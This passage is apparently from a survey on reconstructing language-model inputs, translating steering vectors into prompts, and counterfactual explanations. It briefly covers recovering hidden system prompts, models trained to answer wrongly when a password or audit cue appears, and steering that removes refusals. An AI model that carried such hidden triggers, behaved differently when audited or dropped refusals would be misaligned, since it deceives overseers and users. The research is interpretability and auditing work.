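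A large number of replies to different questions can make up for the missing probabilities. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend the injectivity result from hidden states to output probabilities. Suppose a hidden system prompt s* produced a set of replies, and someone scores each candidate prompt s by how poorly it predicts them. With unlimited data, the average score is

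L(s) = constant + average over questions x of KL( p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s) )

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only when they are identical. Different system prompts almost always give different probabilities, so only s* has the lowest score.

Hu and colleagues tested this with replies that appear to contain no clue to the prompt. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a system prompt telling it to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers 10,000 times. Their method, SALVE, finds a "soft prompt", a set of numerical vectors that predicts the replies well but doesn't correspond to any words. It puts these vectors where the system prompt would go and prompts the model to repeat its system prompt. As the model answers, SALVE keeps the sentences that best predict the number lists. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal.

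The original prompt began "You love cats", and one prompt SALVE recovered described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". SALVE recovered the meaning of the instruction but not its wording. Several older methods that search token by token also found prompts that predicted the numbers better than Qwen's default system prompt, but those prompts were gibberish and none named the animal.

### Predicting text backwards

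With only one reply, a method can still make an informed guess about the prompt. Suhail and colleagues train a model to do this by previous-token prediction, the reverse of what a language model normally learns. They need to see only the text that the target model produces, along with the way it splits text into tokens:

1. For each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary, have the target model write a 256-token passage starting with that token.
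2. Reverse the order of the tokens in each passage, and train a new model from scratch to predict the next token of the reversed text.
3. Train it a little further on 400 real prompts and the target model's replies, also reversed.
4. To invert a reply, reverse it, let the new model continue, and reverse the continuation.

They tested the method on 100 prompts from a collection of user conversations, with replies from the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B. Their "exact match" score of 64.8 can't be the percentage of prompts recovered whole. Each of those prompts would also score 100 on token overlap, so the token-overlap score would be at least 64.8, but it is 63.6.

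Results on the other measures were mixed. On BLEU, which counts short runs of words that two texts share, reverse prediction scored 63 and an earlier text-only method based on T5 scored 41. But the older method did slightly better on the longest sequence of words in common (70 to 67) and on similarity of meaning. Reverse prediction seems to be better at recovering exact wording, but no better at recovering roughly what the user asked. Reverse prediction's BLEU score fell to 17 when the replies came from Llama 2, which uses a different vocabulary.

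The reversed model can also produce several prompts for one reply. Given advice on finding out what competitors charge, it produced seven, including the original question word for word. Another asked what tactics a company could use to learn competitors' pricing strategies, which would probably get much the same advice. A third asked about marketing strategies to attract clients, which seems less likely to get it. Replies to the reconstructed prompts had an average BLEU score of 65 against the original replies, hardly higher than the reconstructed prompts scored against the original prompts. This is weaker evidence than Suhail and colleagues suggest when they conclude that their varied reconstructions lead to very similar replies, so the validity of each prompt still has to be checked.

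### Training an investigator to find inputs that work

If any input that produces the output is acceptable, a model can learn to search for one. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train an "investigator" model that receives a target text and writes prompts to produce it. For the target "over the lazy dog", two good prompts are "The quick brown fox jumps" and "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog". The second is not very informative, because "Repeat after me" works for almost any target.

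Li and colleagues want prompts that are effective, varied and natural. If q is the investigator's distribution over prompts, they maximize

average of log p(y | x) + β₁ H(q) − β₂ H(q, p)

The first term rewards prompts that make the target likely. H(q) is entropy, which is higher when the prompts are more varied. H(q, p) is higher when the target model finds the prompts improbable as text, so subtracting it favors natural language. If both weights are 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt with probability

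p(x | y) ∝ p(x) p(y | x)

This is Bayes' rule. It favors prompts that are likely both to occur and to produce the target, using the model's probability for the prompt, p(x), as a proxy for how often people write it.

Training has three stages. First, the target model, Llama-3.1 8B, continues a million 64-token openings from web pages, and the investigator learns to predict each opening from its continuation. The predicted openings are usually on the right topic but often do not make the desired output likely. Second, the investigator writes several prompts for each output and learns, through direct preference optimization (DPO), to prefer those that make the output more likely. After this stage, it often relies on "repeat after me" prompts. The third stage therefore repeats DPO with a penalty for prompts that the investigator would have written in earlier rounds. For the output "most inexhaustible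 source of magic", the investigator in a later round wrote a prompt that introduced a famous quotation from J. K. Rowling and stopped at "Words are our".

The test used 4,096 continuations of web text. Scores closer to zero mean that the prompts made the target more likely:

| Investigator | Average score | Average of best scores | Variety (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
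| After DPO | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| All rounds combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

DPO gave the best average but less than half the variety of the first stage. The combined investigator's typical prompt was worse than DPO's, but it did better when only the best of several sampled prompts was kept for each target.

Li and colleagues also use this approach for behaviors that no single text defines, such as repeating a common misconception. One model writes a reply that shows the behavior, and the investigator looks for a prompt that leads to such a reply. To get Llama to repeat the myth that red capes anger bulls, the investigator asked what visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and Llama's answer included the color of the cape. Given 25 attempts per misconception, the combined investigator succeeded about 85 percent of the time. Llama also judged the replies, so the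 figure depends on how reliably it detects misconceptions in its own replies.

### Writing text that activates a chosen feature

The target of a backward search can also be something inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's hidden states down into many features, each of which ideally represents one concept. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, test how well different methods can write text that strongly activates a chosen feature. An unrestricted search tends to produce strings of unrelated tokens, so most of the methods they compare also reward fluency. For a text x of n tokens, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO) maximizes

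f(x) + (λ/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ

where f(x) is the strength of the feature and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i. EPO uses gradients to suggest token replacements, and keeps the best text for each of several values of λ. A low λ gives strong activation and awkward text, while a high λ gives weaker activation and more natural text.

Changing one token at a time can leave EPO stuck, because a better sentence may require several changes at once. To address this, Graham and colleagues tried having GPT-4o periodically write new candidates based on EPO's best texts. They also tried keeping the tokens that activate the feature most, plus a few random ones, and having another language model fill in the rest.

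The comparison included only texts whose predictability was similar to that of human writing. Across 205 features, plain EPO activated the feature more strongly than GPT-4o's attempts in 97 percent of cases, even though GPT-4o had a description of the feature and examples of text that activates it. GPT-4o's text was more fluent. The version of EPO that fills in the remaining tokens beat plain EPO on 60 percent of features. Some results also corrected an impression left by the examples. For instance, one feature seemed to respond to recent celebrities, but EPO found text about famous people from the past that activated it more strongly.

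An input can strongly affect the output through an unwanted shortcut. In another task, methods had to rewrite one sentence of a story so that a different word became the likely ending, which makes the result a contrastive edit. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the ending had to change from experts finding the plan "sound" to finding it "rash". EPO produced the sentence "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which made "rash" more likely by suggesting the skin condition.

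The search also needs some sign that it is getting closer. Graham and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to science questions whenever a secret password appeared, then used EPO to look for the password. It found a one-word password in 5 percent of attempts and never found a longer one, probably because part of a password has no effect on the answers. Another model gave wrong answers when the text suggested that the model was being audited. Searching for text that led to wrong answers never found anything similar to this trigger. The researchers then trained a detector to recognize the trigger from the model's hidden states, and used EPO to find text that maximized the detector's signal. Nearly all the resulting texts made the model answer wrongly, but building the detector required examples of the trigger that the search was supposed to find.

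## When a reconstructed input explains the output

A reconstructed input shows that some text would have been enough to produce the output, but not that the actual input produced it in the same way. For example, the reconstructed question about the limping Labrador would have produced the warning about ibuprofen, but the parent got that warning without mentioning a dog.

Deleting the line about the pet shop from the system prompt could show the difference. The Labrador question would probably still get a warning about dogs, because the question itself mentions one. If the parent's message now gets advice about children, then the shop's instructions were the reason the original answer to the parent was about dogs. Someone with only the reconstructed input would look for the cause in the customer's message and miss the instructions.

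### How likely people are to write the input

Sometimes nobody knows the actual input, for instance when all that survives is a screenshot of the reply. A reconstructed input is then a guess about what somebody wrote. A good guess has to be something people are likely to write (its prior probability) as well as something the model is likely to answer with this reply. Suppose the figures for two candidates are as follows:

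| Candidate | Prior probability | Probability of the reply | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Repeat this sentence," followed by the warning | 1 in a billion | 0.99 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The question about the Labrador | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The Labrador question is about 100 times more likely to be the source of the output. But a search for the input that makes the output most probable returns the instruction to repeat the sentence, which would work for almost any sentence and so explains nothing about this one.

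In Li and colleagues' objective, the weight β₂ sets how much the prior counts. In this example, the repeat instruction again scores higher if β₂ is below about 0.5, because 0.99 × (10⁻⁹)^β₂ is then larger than 0.01 × (10⁻⁵)^β₂.

The Labrador question is likelier than the repeat instruction, but that doesn't make it likely, since thousands of other messages could have led to the same warning. It makes more sense to add up the probabilities of similar messages and conclude that the writer probably asked about a dog. The prior also depends on who is writing. A language model's general estimate would be too low for a pet shop, whose customers ask about dogs far more often than most people do.

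Even a perfect prior points to the wrong input in an unusual case. Suppose one in 1,000 questions about ibuprofen that reach the shop concerns a child, and the model gives the dog warning in reply to 70 percent of those and 95 percent of the rest. Given only the warning, the probability that the question concerned a child is

(0.001 × 0.70) / (0.001 × 0.70 + 0.999 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0007

This is the right estimate for such warnings in general, but it would lead us astray about the parent.

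Someone who already has the parent's message doesn't need to guess what input produced the reply. They want to know which part of the message or the instructions had the effect, and the prior is irrelevant to that question. The reconstructed input can still suggest that the model treated the child as a dog, but testing this requires editing the actual message. If "my 12-year-old dog" leaves the reply almost unchanged and "my 12-year-old child" changes it completely, that explanation gains support.

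### When no readable input caused the behavior

Some behaviors have causes that aren't text. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's hidden states while the model runs. To make one for German, researchers can average the hidden states for German texts and subtract the average for English texts. Steering with a vector v at strength α changes each hidden state h to h + αv. A model steered this way may answer "How do I bake bread?" in German, though nothing in the question explains why. Behavior can also be hard to explain from the text when it comes from fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, or from soft prompts, which are numerical vectors that can take the place of words in a prompt.

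Fine-tuning can be similar to steering. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to prefer either risky or safe options and looked at what the fine-tuning added to one layer's output. The additions for different tokens lay almost exactly along one line. A single steering vector, trained from scratch, changed the model's behavior about as well as fine-tuning did. They studied only a few tasks, mostly ones in which the model learns one general idea, so other kinds of fine-tuning may be harder to reduce to a vector.

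For a cause of this kind, a reconstructed prompt serves as a translation into readable text. The prompt "Answer in German" is claimed to have the same effect as the steering vector, although it did not cause the steered model's reply.

### Matching activations as well as text

One way to translate a soft prompt into readable text is to give the replies it produces to a model trained to predict text backwards. Training this model doesn't require a large collection of soft prompts, because a soft prompt influences the reply much as a readable prompt does. But the model may return any plausible opening rather than a prompt with the same effect as the soft prompt.

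A stricter search would also compare activations, the numbers the model computes internally. With c as the original condition and t as a candidate prompt, it would look for the t that minimizes

mean squared error (activations on the reply given c, activations on the reply given t)

This has several drawbacks:

- Gradients cannot pass through the choice of a word, so the search has to use reinforcement learning or some form of sampling, which is expensive.
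- If one model both writes the prompts and supplies the activations, training it changes the target.
- The resulting method works for only one model, while a method that matches text alone could in principle work for any.
- The best match may be incoherent, like the sentence about shingles that Graham and colleagues got. Even an odd prompt might still give a general sense of the condition.

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, came close to this idea in practice. Akar searched for a 20-token suffix that, when added to a question, would have the same effect as a steering vector for German. The search minimizes

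L(s) = Σ ‖a(s) − t‖²

where a(s) is an activation when the prompt includes the suffix s, and t is the same activation without the suffix but with the vector added. The sum runs over four layers and over the fixed markers that come between the user's message and the reply. These markers are the same for every question, unlike the words of the reply.

Akar optimized each suffix on 20 questions and tested it on 30 new ones. The suffixes were mostly unreadable, so Akar had another language model rewrite them as fluent text, either halfway through the search or at the end. The table shows how many of the 30 new questions got a German answer:

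| Model under study | Rewriting model | No rewriting | Rewritten halfway | Rewritten at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GPT-5.5 | 22 | 29 | 21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 25 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5.5 | 29 | 30 | 28 |

After the halfway rewriting, the search kept replacing tokens for another 125 steps, so the final text may no longer have been fluent. Only the last column gives results for the text exactly as the other model wrote it, and the zero there means rewriting can lose the effect entirely. Rewriting halfway gave more German answers without bringing the activations noticeably closer to their target, so a closer match inside the model doesn't explain the improvement.

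### How far prompts and steering are equivalent

Steering a model almost surely produces activations that no prompt can match exactly. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They adapt the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost never share a hidden state, replacing one prompt's state with a steered state. Prompts can produce only a countable set of hidden states, and a steered state almost surely falls outside it. The result holds even for steering vectors made by subtracting averages, although these vectors depend on the model's parameters. If someone designs a vector to match a prompt's state at one token, the states almost surely diverge at the next.

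But an exact match is too strict a standard for translating a steered state into a prompt, since even "Answer in German" and "Please answer in German" almost never produce identical hidden states. The theorem also concerns only hidden states, so it doesn't rule out a prompt that leads to the same replies. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered state.

Experiments by Mishra and colleagues show that closeness between activations can be a poor guide to behavior. They took steered hidden states from three small models and found the nearest token at each position. In most cases this recovered the original prompt, which produced unsteered replies. They also steered Llama-3.2-1B so that it stopped refusing certain requests, then tried to get the same behavior by putting example exchanges in the prompt. With 32 or 64 examples the behavior appeared, but the activations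 were farther from the steered ones than with no examples. Mishra and colleagues infer that the examples work by a different mechanism than steering. That may be right, but a long list of examples also changes the activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, which could explain the greater distance.

Activations can still help identify a prompt that merely dictates the answer. When Mishra and colleagues used an automatic prompt optimizer to reproduce a steered reply, the optimizer typically wrote a prompt that quoted part of the reply and asked the model to repeat it. They then told Llama-3.2-1B to copy a steered reply from its prompt. The model copied it word for word, but its activations did not align with those of the steered model.

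*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) works in the opposite direction, training a form of steering to imitate a prompt. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, but Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt strongly changes the activations at some tokens of the reply and barely affects others, so their version adjusts its strength from token to token. As a fairer standard than an exact match, they measured how much the activations differ between prompts that ask for the same trait in different words. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the trained steering produced activations closer to the original prompt's than these equivalent prompts did, from the tenth layer onward.

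Training barely improved the match for several kinds of formatting instruction, which suggests that adjusting the strength of a single vector at each layer cannot imitate them. Some vectors may likewise have no short equivalent in words.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats examples in a prompt and steering as two ways of changing a language model's beliefs. Its mathematical model fits their combined effect on the behavior of Llama-3.1-8B. Mishra and colleagues call this a useful abstraction but object that steering can produce internal states that no set of examples could. These positions are compatible because examples and steering can have similar effects on behavior and still leave the language model in different internal states.

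Even if a prompt perfectly reproduced a steering vector's effect on behavior, it would not identify the vector. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested two models and five traits, reports that many different vectors have the same effect on a model's outputs. One prompt could therefore match all of them equally well.

### The substitution test

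If a translation is supposed to have the same effect as the original condition, one can put it in the condition's place and see:

1. Choose questions that the search for the translation never used.
2. Sample replies to them under the original condition c.
3. Remove c, put the translation t in its place, and sample replies to the same questions.
4. Sample replies with neither, to see how much difference c makes.
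5. Compare the three sets.

A repeat instruction fails this test immediately. In reply to a question about baking bread, it would give the warning about ibuprofen again.

The questions must be ones where the condition affects the output. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) found that the system prompt accounted for 43 percent of the variation in similarity between outputs on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that models solve step by step, but only 2 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly have one standard answer. On questions like MMLU's, almost any translation would seem to work.

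Prompt Detective, a statistical method that appears in *Don't Change My View* (2025), can make this comparison. Levin and colleagues designed it to check whether a chatbot uses a particular system prompt. For each question, it samples several replies under each of two prompts, converts them to embeddings, and measures how similar the two groups' average embeddings are. It then shuffles the replies between the groups many times. If the real groups are less similar than nearly all the shuffled ones, the prompts have different effects.

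Finding no difference proves much less. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) points out that such a test detects only differences that the chosen similarity score can register. It would be more informative to estimate how much of the original effect the translation keeps. Let D be the average distance between two sets of replies, c′ a second batch of replies under the original condition, and ∅ the absence of any condition. Then

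share kept = 1 − [D(c, t) − D(c, c′)] / [D(c, ∅) − D(c, c′)]

Suppose replies under the original condition differ on average by 0.1 from each other, 0.2 from the translation's replies, and 0.5 from ordinary replies. Subtracting the 0.1 baseline from the other two differences leaves 0.1 and 0.4, so the translation keeps 1 − 0.1/0.4, or 75 percent, of the effect.

### What researchers have tested so far

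Researchers have tested translations on new questions, but have scored only some aspects of each reply. Akar checked only whether the replies were in German and free of repetition, so a suffix could have got full marks even if the replies had nothing to do with the questions.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) made a more direct substitution. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B and trained only the numbers that represent it, until using the word to request an answer produced a trait such as flattery. They then asked Gemma a dozen questions about what the word meant, had a Gemini model summarize the answers as an instruction, and replaced the word with that instruction. The scores below come from 100 new questions, on a scale where 0 percent is Gemma's normal behavior and 100 percent is the level of the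 trait in the training examples.

| Trait | New word | Instruction in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% |
| Average of all seven traits | 92% | 83% |

The averages make the instructions look closer to the words than they were, because an instruction that is too strong offsets one that is too weak. Over the seven traits, the typical gap between word and instruction is 18 points, rather than the 9 that the averages suggest. The instruction for wrong answers told Gemma, among other things, to reply with a random word or a string of random characters. Such replies are wrong, but the scores don't measure whether they resemble the wrong answers the new word produced.

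A translation can also work without making sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" when asked for synonyms of the word it had learned for single-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues requested "a lack answer", the average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The substitution partly worked, but nobody would have predicted shorter answers from the word "lack".

Translating soft prompts into words has kept less of their effect. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to turn a soft prompt's numbers into a written description of its task. They used these descriptions as prompts on tasks the translator had not seen, keeping the best of ten for each task. The outputs' average overlap with the correct answers was 0.22, about 32 percent of the soft prompts' 0.70. The tasks' own written instructions scored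 only slightly higher, so part of the loss probably comes from the limits of written instructions rather than from poor translation.

This experiment compares outputs with correct answers, whereas the substitution test would compare them with the soft prompt's own outputs, including its mistakes. The difference matters because Kongsomjit and colleagues trained the translator on descriptions of what each soft prompt was supposed to do. A second translator, for classification tasks, seemed to identify the right categories even when the soft prompt performed poorly. The researchers count this as a strength, but a faithful translation of a bad soft prompt should perform poorly too.

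The formula for the share kept requires comparing whole replies under the original condition with whole replies under its translation, and none of these three studies does this. Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with steering vectors, not with prompts. Applying the formula to fine-tuning would mean giving the translation to the model as it was before fine-tuning and comparing its replies with the fine-tuned model's.

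## Choosing among several valid counterfactuals

Adding "son" to the parent's message is one way to stop the pet shop's chatbot from warning about dogs. Writing "my 12-year-old child" would probably work too, and so might deleting the line about the pet shop. Most behaviors have several valid edits, because a reply depends on many parts of the input and each part can change in many ways. Anyone who reports just one edit has chosen it over others that readers usually can't see.

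### Redundant and joint causes

Suppose the shop's instructions contain two lines, "You help customers of a pet shop" and "Most questions we get are about dogs", while the parent's message stays the same. In the first table, either line alone is enough to produce the warning. "Yes" means the behavior rate is above the chosen threshold.

| Pet shop line | Dogs line | Warning about dogs |
|---|---|---|
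| present | present | yes |
| present | deleted | yes |
| deleted | present | yes |
| deleted | deleted | no |

When either of two lines in the input is enough to cause a mistake, deleting only one changes nothing, so an engineer who tests the lines one at a time will conclude that neither matters. The only irreducible edit deletes both. Readers who see that edit will naturally but wrongly think that the model needed both lines to make the mistake.

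In the second table, the model does need both lines:

| Pet shop line | Dogs line | Warning about dogs |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | yes |
| present | deleted | no |
| deleted | present | no |
| deleted | deleted | no |

Now there are two irreducible edits, each deleting a single line. If the engineer reports only that deleting the dogs line stops the warning, readers will blame that line and assume the other played no part. An irreducible edit can therefore delete one line even though the warning depends on both being present, or delete both lines when either would trigger the warning alone. Running the model with both lines, each line alone, and neither line shows which is the case.

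The number of irreducible edits can grow quickly. Deleting text stops the warning only if it breaks up every combination of phrases that could produce it. If three separate pairs of phrases would each produce the warning, the edit has to remove one phrase from each pair, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to do that. Ten such pairs would give 1,024. Rewording adds many more edits, since each phrase has many possible replacements.

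### How many edits a search finds

Goethals and colleagues counted the explanations that PCE-1, their search by masking, found for each prompt:

| Behavior | Model | Average number of explanations | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning stories | Llama | 3.06 | 1.12 words |
| Right-leaning stories | OLMo | 4.77 | 1.04 words |
| Toxic replies | Llama | 5.00 | 1.08 words |
| Toxic replies | OLMo | 4.43 | 1.15 words |
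| Negative stories | Llama | 2.47 | 2.16 sentences |
| Negative stories | OLMo | 2.40 | 2.22 sentences |

The search stopped after five explanations or 60 seconds, so the highest averages are lower bounds. Every prompt in the 5.00 average reached the five-explanation cap, as did at least three-quarters of those in the 4.77 average. The cap may also make the explanations look smaller than they are, because PCE-1 tries single words first. Once five single words have passed, it stops before testing any pairs, so it can't find redundant causes. Chance may inflate some of the other counts, since each headline edit was tested with only ten replies.

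One prompt from the toxicity study resembles the second truth table. In a sentence about how Breitbart, under Bannon, published a call to fly the Confederate flag, masking any one of "Under", "Bannon", "call", "published" or "high" reduced Llama's toxic replies from 9 in 100 runs to 2 or fewer. These rare replies probably depended on most of the sentence, but someone who saw only one of the edits would blame a single word, such as the name "Bannon" or the preposition "Under".

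A story prompt about dog ownership combines both patterns. Llama's stories had an average negativity score of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Masking the sentence "Any infringement on dog ownership is immoral" brought the average to zero or below only when the search also masked one of two other sentences. If these were the only edits that worked, the quoted sentence alone was enough to keep the stories negative, and so were the other two together.

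### The power to choose

Different methods also choose different edits. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compare the results of nine algorithms, including four versions of one method, for a person whom a model had refused credit. Martens and Provost's SEDC changed only the bank account field, and DiCE changed only the field for other investments. A third algorithm changed all fourteen fields, including the applicant's sex, and a fourth found no counterfactual. By switching algorithms, a lender could include any of the fourteen fields in the explanation. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, confirmed across several datasets and classifiers that a provider can often include or leave out a given feature.

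Having several valid counterfactuals helps engineers debug their own model, because they can learn more from several edits than from one. A bank explaining why it refused a loan may instead pick the counterfactual that suits its interests. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one under the provider's own ranking rule. In their example, a bank claims to prefer explanations that change few features. It tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work. It doesn't mention that she would also have got the loan if she were a man, which changes only one feature.

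Choosing the ranking rule afterwards makes this harder to catch. In another of their examples, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The counterfactual with the fewest changes raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. If the bank puts all the features on a common scale and picks the nearest counterfactual, she is a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. The distance to this counterfactual is 1.025, almost the same as the 1.044 to the one that changes her gender. Both rules are reasonable, so the bank could look at the results and then announce the rule that hides the role of gender.

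Hinns and colleagues tested how well an auditor could detect such choices, using census records and a version of DiCE that swaps in values from other people's records until the prediction changes. The imaginary provider claimed to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor who reran the stated procedure on the first ten people found nothing wrong, but rerunning it on the first 100 showed that eight explanations changed more features than necessary.

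An auditor without the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, has an even harder task. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons with different seeds, explanations that avoided the sensitive features changed fewer features on average than unrestricted ones, so cherry-picking doesn't reliably make explanations look worse.

Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the whole procedure in advance, including the seeds and the amount of computation. They prefer to limit the number of model runs rather than the time. PCE-1's 60-second limit is a flaw because a faster computer may find different explanations in that time. But repeating a declared procedure can't rule out that the provider tried others first.

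Similarly, the pet shop could truthfully tell the parent that adding the word "child" would have produced the right advice, without mentioning that deleting a line from the shop's own instructions would have too.

### What each remedy costs the reader

One remedy is to offer several different edits. Wachter and colleagues already suggested that a diverse range may help more than the closest counterfactual. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan built DiCE for this purpose in 2020. It generates k counterfactuals c₁ to c_k together and minimizes

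average prediction loss + λ₁ (average distance from x) − λ₂ det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The prediction loss is high when a counterfactual fails to produce the desired output. The determinant det(K) rewards counterfactuals that differ from one another. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if d = 1.

This variety requires larger edits, and the reader then has to choose among them. The edits may also be less varied than they look. "My son", "my child" and "she's in sixth grade" are worded differently, but all three imply that the 12-year-old is human. A provider can still run DiCE privately and share only one of its results.

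Ranking counterfactuals by distance gives the reader a single answer that others can check, but it doesn't show whether the causes are redundant or joint. The ranking also depends on how the distance measure compares features with different units. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) imagine one lender whose data equates a year in the same job with $5,000 of income, and another whose data equates it with $10,000. The two lenders may give the same applicant different explanations, and neither scale reflects how hard the changes are for that person.

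Reporting every valid counterfactual would avoid both problems, but finding them all takes many model runs. A twelve-word prompt has 4,095 combinations of words to mask, so sampling ten replies for each combination takes 40,950 runs. Skipping combinations that contain a known explanation avoids some of these runs, but in a longer search, more edits will pass as valid by chance. The reader also has to make sense of a long list. Barocas and colleagues add that a firm may refuse to provide the full set, because enough counterfactuals would let someone reconstruct the model.

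The last remedy is to look for patterns across many prompts. Goethals and colleagues did this when they ranked headline words to pick new headlines. "Netanyahu" was more strongly associated with right-leaning stories from Llama, and "IDF", the abbreviation for Israel's army, with right-leaning stories from OLMo. This suggests that both models respond to the same topic, which would be hard to see in any one headline.

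A summary like this no longer explains why the model wrote a particular story, and counting single words doesn't show which words appeared together in an explanation. Most words appeared in only one explanation, so the summary leaves out much of what the search found. Summarizing this way also requires units that recur across prompts. The story prompts shared almost no sentences, so Goethals and colleagues couldn't summarize the sentences this way.

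The summary is probably worth these drawbacks for a developer looking for a general fault. Someone who wants to know about one reply is better off with a short list of irreducible edits, as long as it comes with a description of how the search worked and where it stopped.

### Who can act on an edit

Counterfactuals often describe changes that a person subject to a decision cannot make, although *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), a review of this field, lists directly describing actions a person can take as one of their advantages. Altmeyer and colleagues distinguish limits on the values a feature can have from limits on whether it can change. Age, for example, can only rise, and they note that it may be sensible to treat it as fixed, since few people can wait years for a loan.

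Even when a feature can change, the action that changes it may also affect other features. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an applicant who needs a higher income. Moving to a better-paid job would reset the applicant's length of employment, which might cancel the benefit of the higher income. Waiting for a raise would increase both income and length of employment, so a smaller raise than the explanation specifies might be enough.

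They find other hidden assumptions behind this kind of advice. It ignores the rest of the applicant's life, such as a need to change jobs for better health insurance. It also assumes that the model will stay the same while the applicant follows the advice, although lenders routinely retrain their models. They cite a proposal by Wachter and colleagues to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if the model changes. The advice also assumes that increasing a favorable trait always helps, but a model might favor people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so that someone who overshoots is refused again. Loans also come at different interest rates, and a lender could base its advice on the rate that earns it the most.

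The parent is in a much better position, because they can act on the counterfactual by editing their message, which takes a few seconds. But the parent controls only that message. If the two lines in the shop's instructions are redundant causes, the parent can't delete either one, but adding information to the message, such as "child", can still work.

The developer of the shop's chatbot, by contrast, can delete a line from the instructions but can't make customers write "child". They also need a change that works for thousands of messages. Deleting the pet shop line might fix the reply to the parent but lead the model to suggest a human dose for a limping dog. If the mistake happens only when both lines are present, the developer can delete the less useful one, but if either line is enough to cause it, deleting just one won't fix it.

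### The cause in the input and the advice to follow

Goethals and colleagues observe that researchers sometimes confuse what in the input caused an output with what someone should do about it. Discarding edits that the recipient can't carry out makes sense when giving advice, but it can remove the most important cause when explaining the output.

Barocas and colleagues argue that an explanation that favors features that are easy to change may conceal that a refusal depended largely on the applicant's race, and lead the applicant to think the outcome was under their control. They contrast such explanations with those required by US credit law, under which lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, usually no more than four. One method in the official guidance lists the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below average. Some of these may be impossible to change, but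 knowing them can help an applicant decide whether to contest the decision.

A counterfactual can identify a cause but make no sense as advice. In a September 2026 clinical study, Purkayastha and colleagues asked six models to change medical exam questions as little as possible so that a different answer would become correct. One question was about the first dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a man who weighed 50 kilograms. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, changed his weight to 100 kilograms, and its answer rose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. The edit correctly identifies weight as a factor in the dose. Doubling his weight isn't sensible advice for the patient, but a nurse might use the explanation as a reason to check his recorded weight.

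Only 228 of the 900 attempts, or 25.3 percent, met the study's standard, which required an edit to be plausible, small and effective. In another 175, the edit changed the answer but also changed too much of the case, so about 45 percent of attempts had the intended effect. The most common failure, in 385 attempts, was that the answer stayed the same. For example, GPT-4o mini changed the patient in one case from a 24-year-old man with inflamed bowels to a woman and gave the same answer. MedGemma did best, with 63.3 percent of its edits meeting the standard. A version of Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs answered 81.6 percent of the original questions correctly, but only 10 percent of its edits met the standard. No doctors checked the results, and GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, made most of the plausibility judgments.

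The same models often changed their answers after an added sentence gave the patient's race and sex. A hospital would want to know this even if changing a laboratory result would also change the answer, so an explanation that gives only one valid clinical edit could leave out something important. The number of changed answers probably overstates the effect, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7 and some answers would have changed on a second run without any edit.

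Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so a refused loan could qualify.

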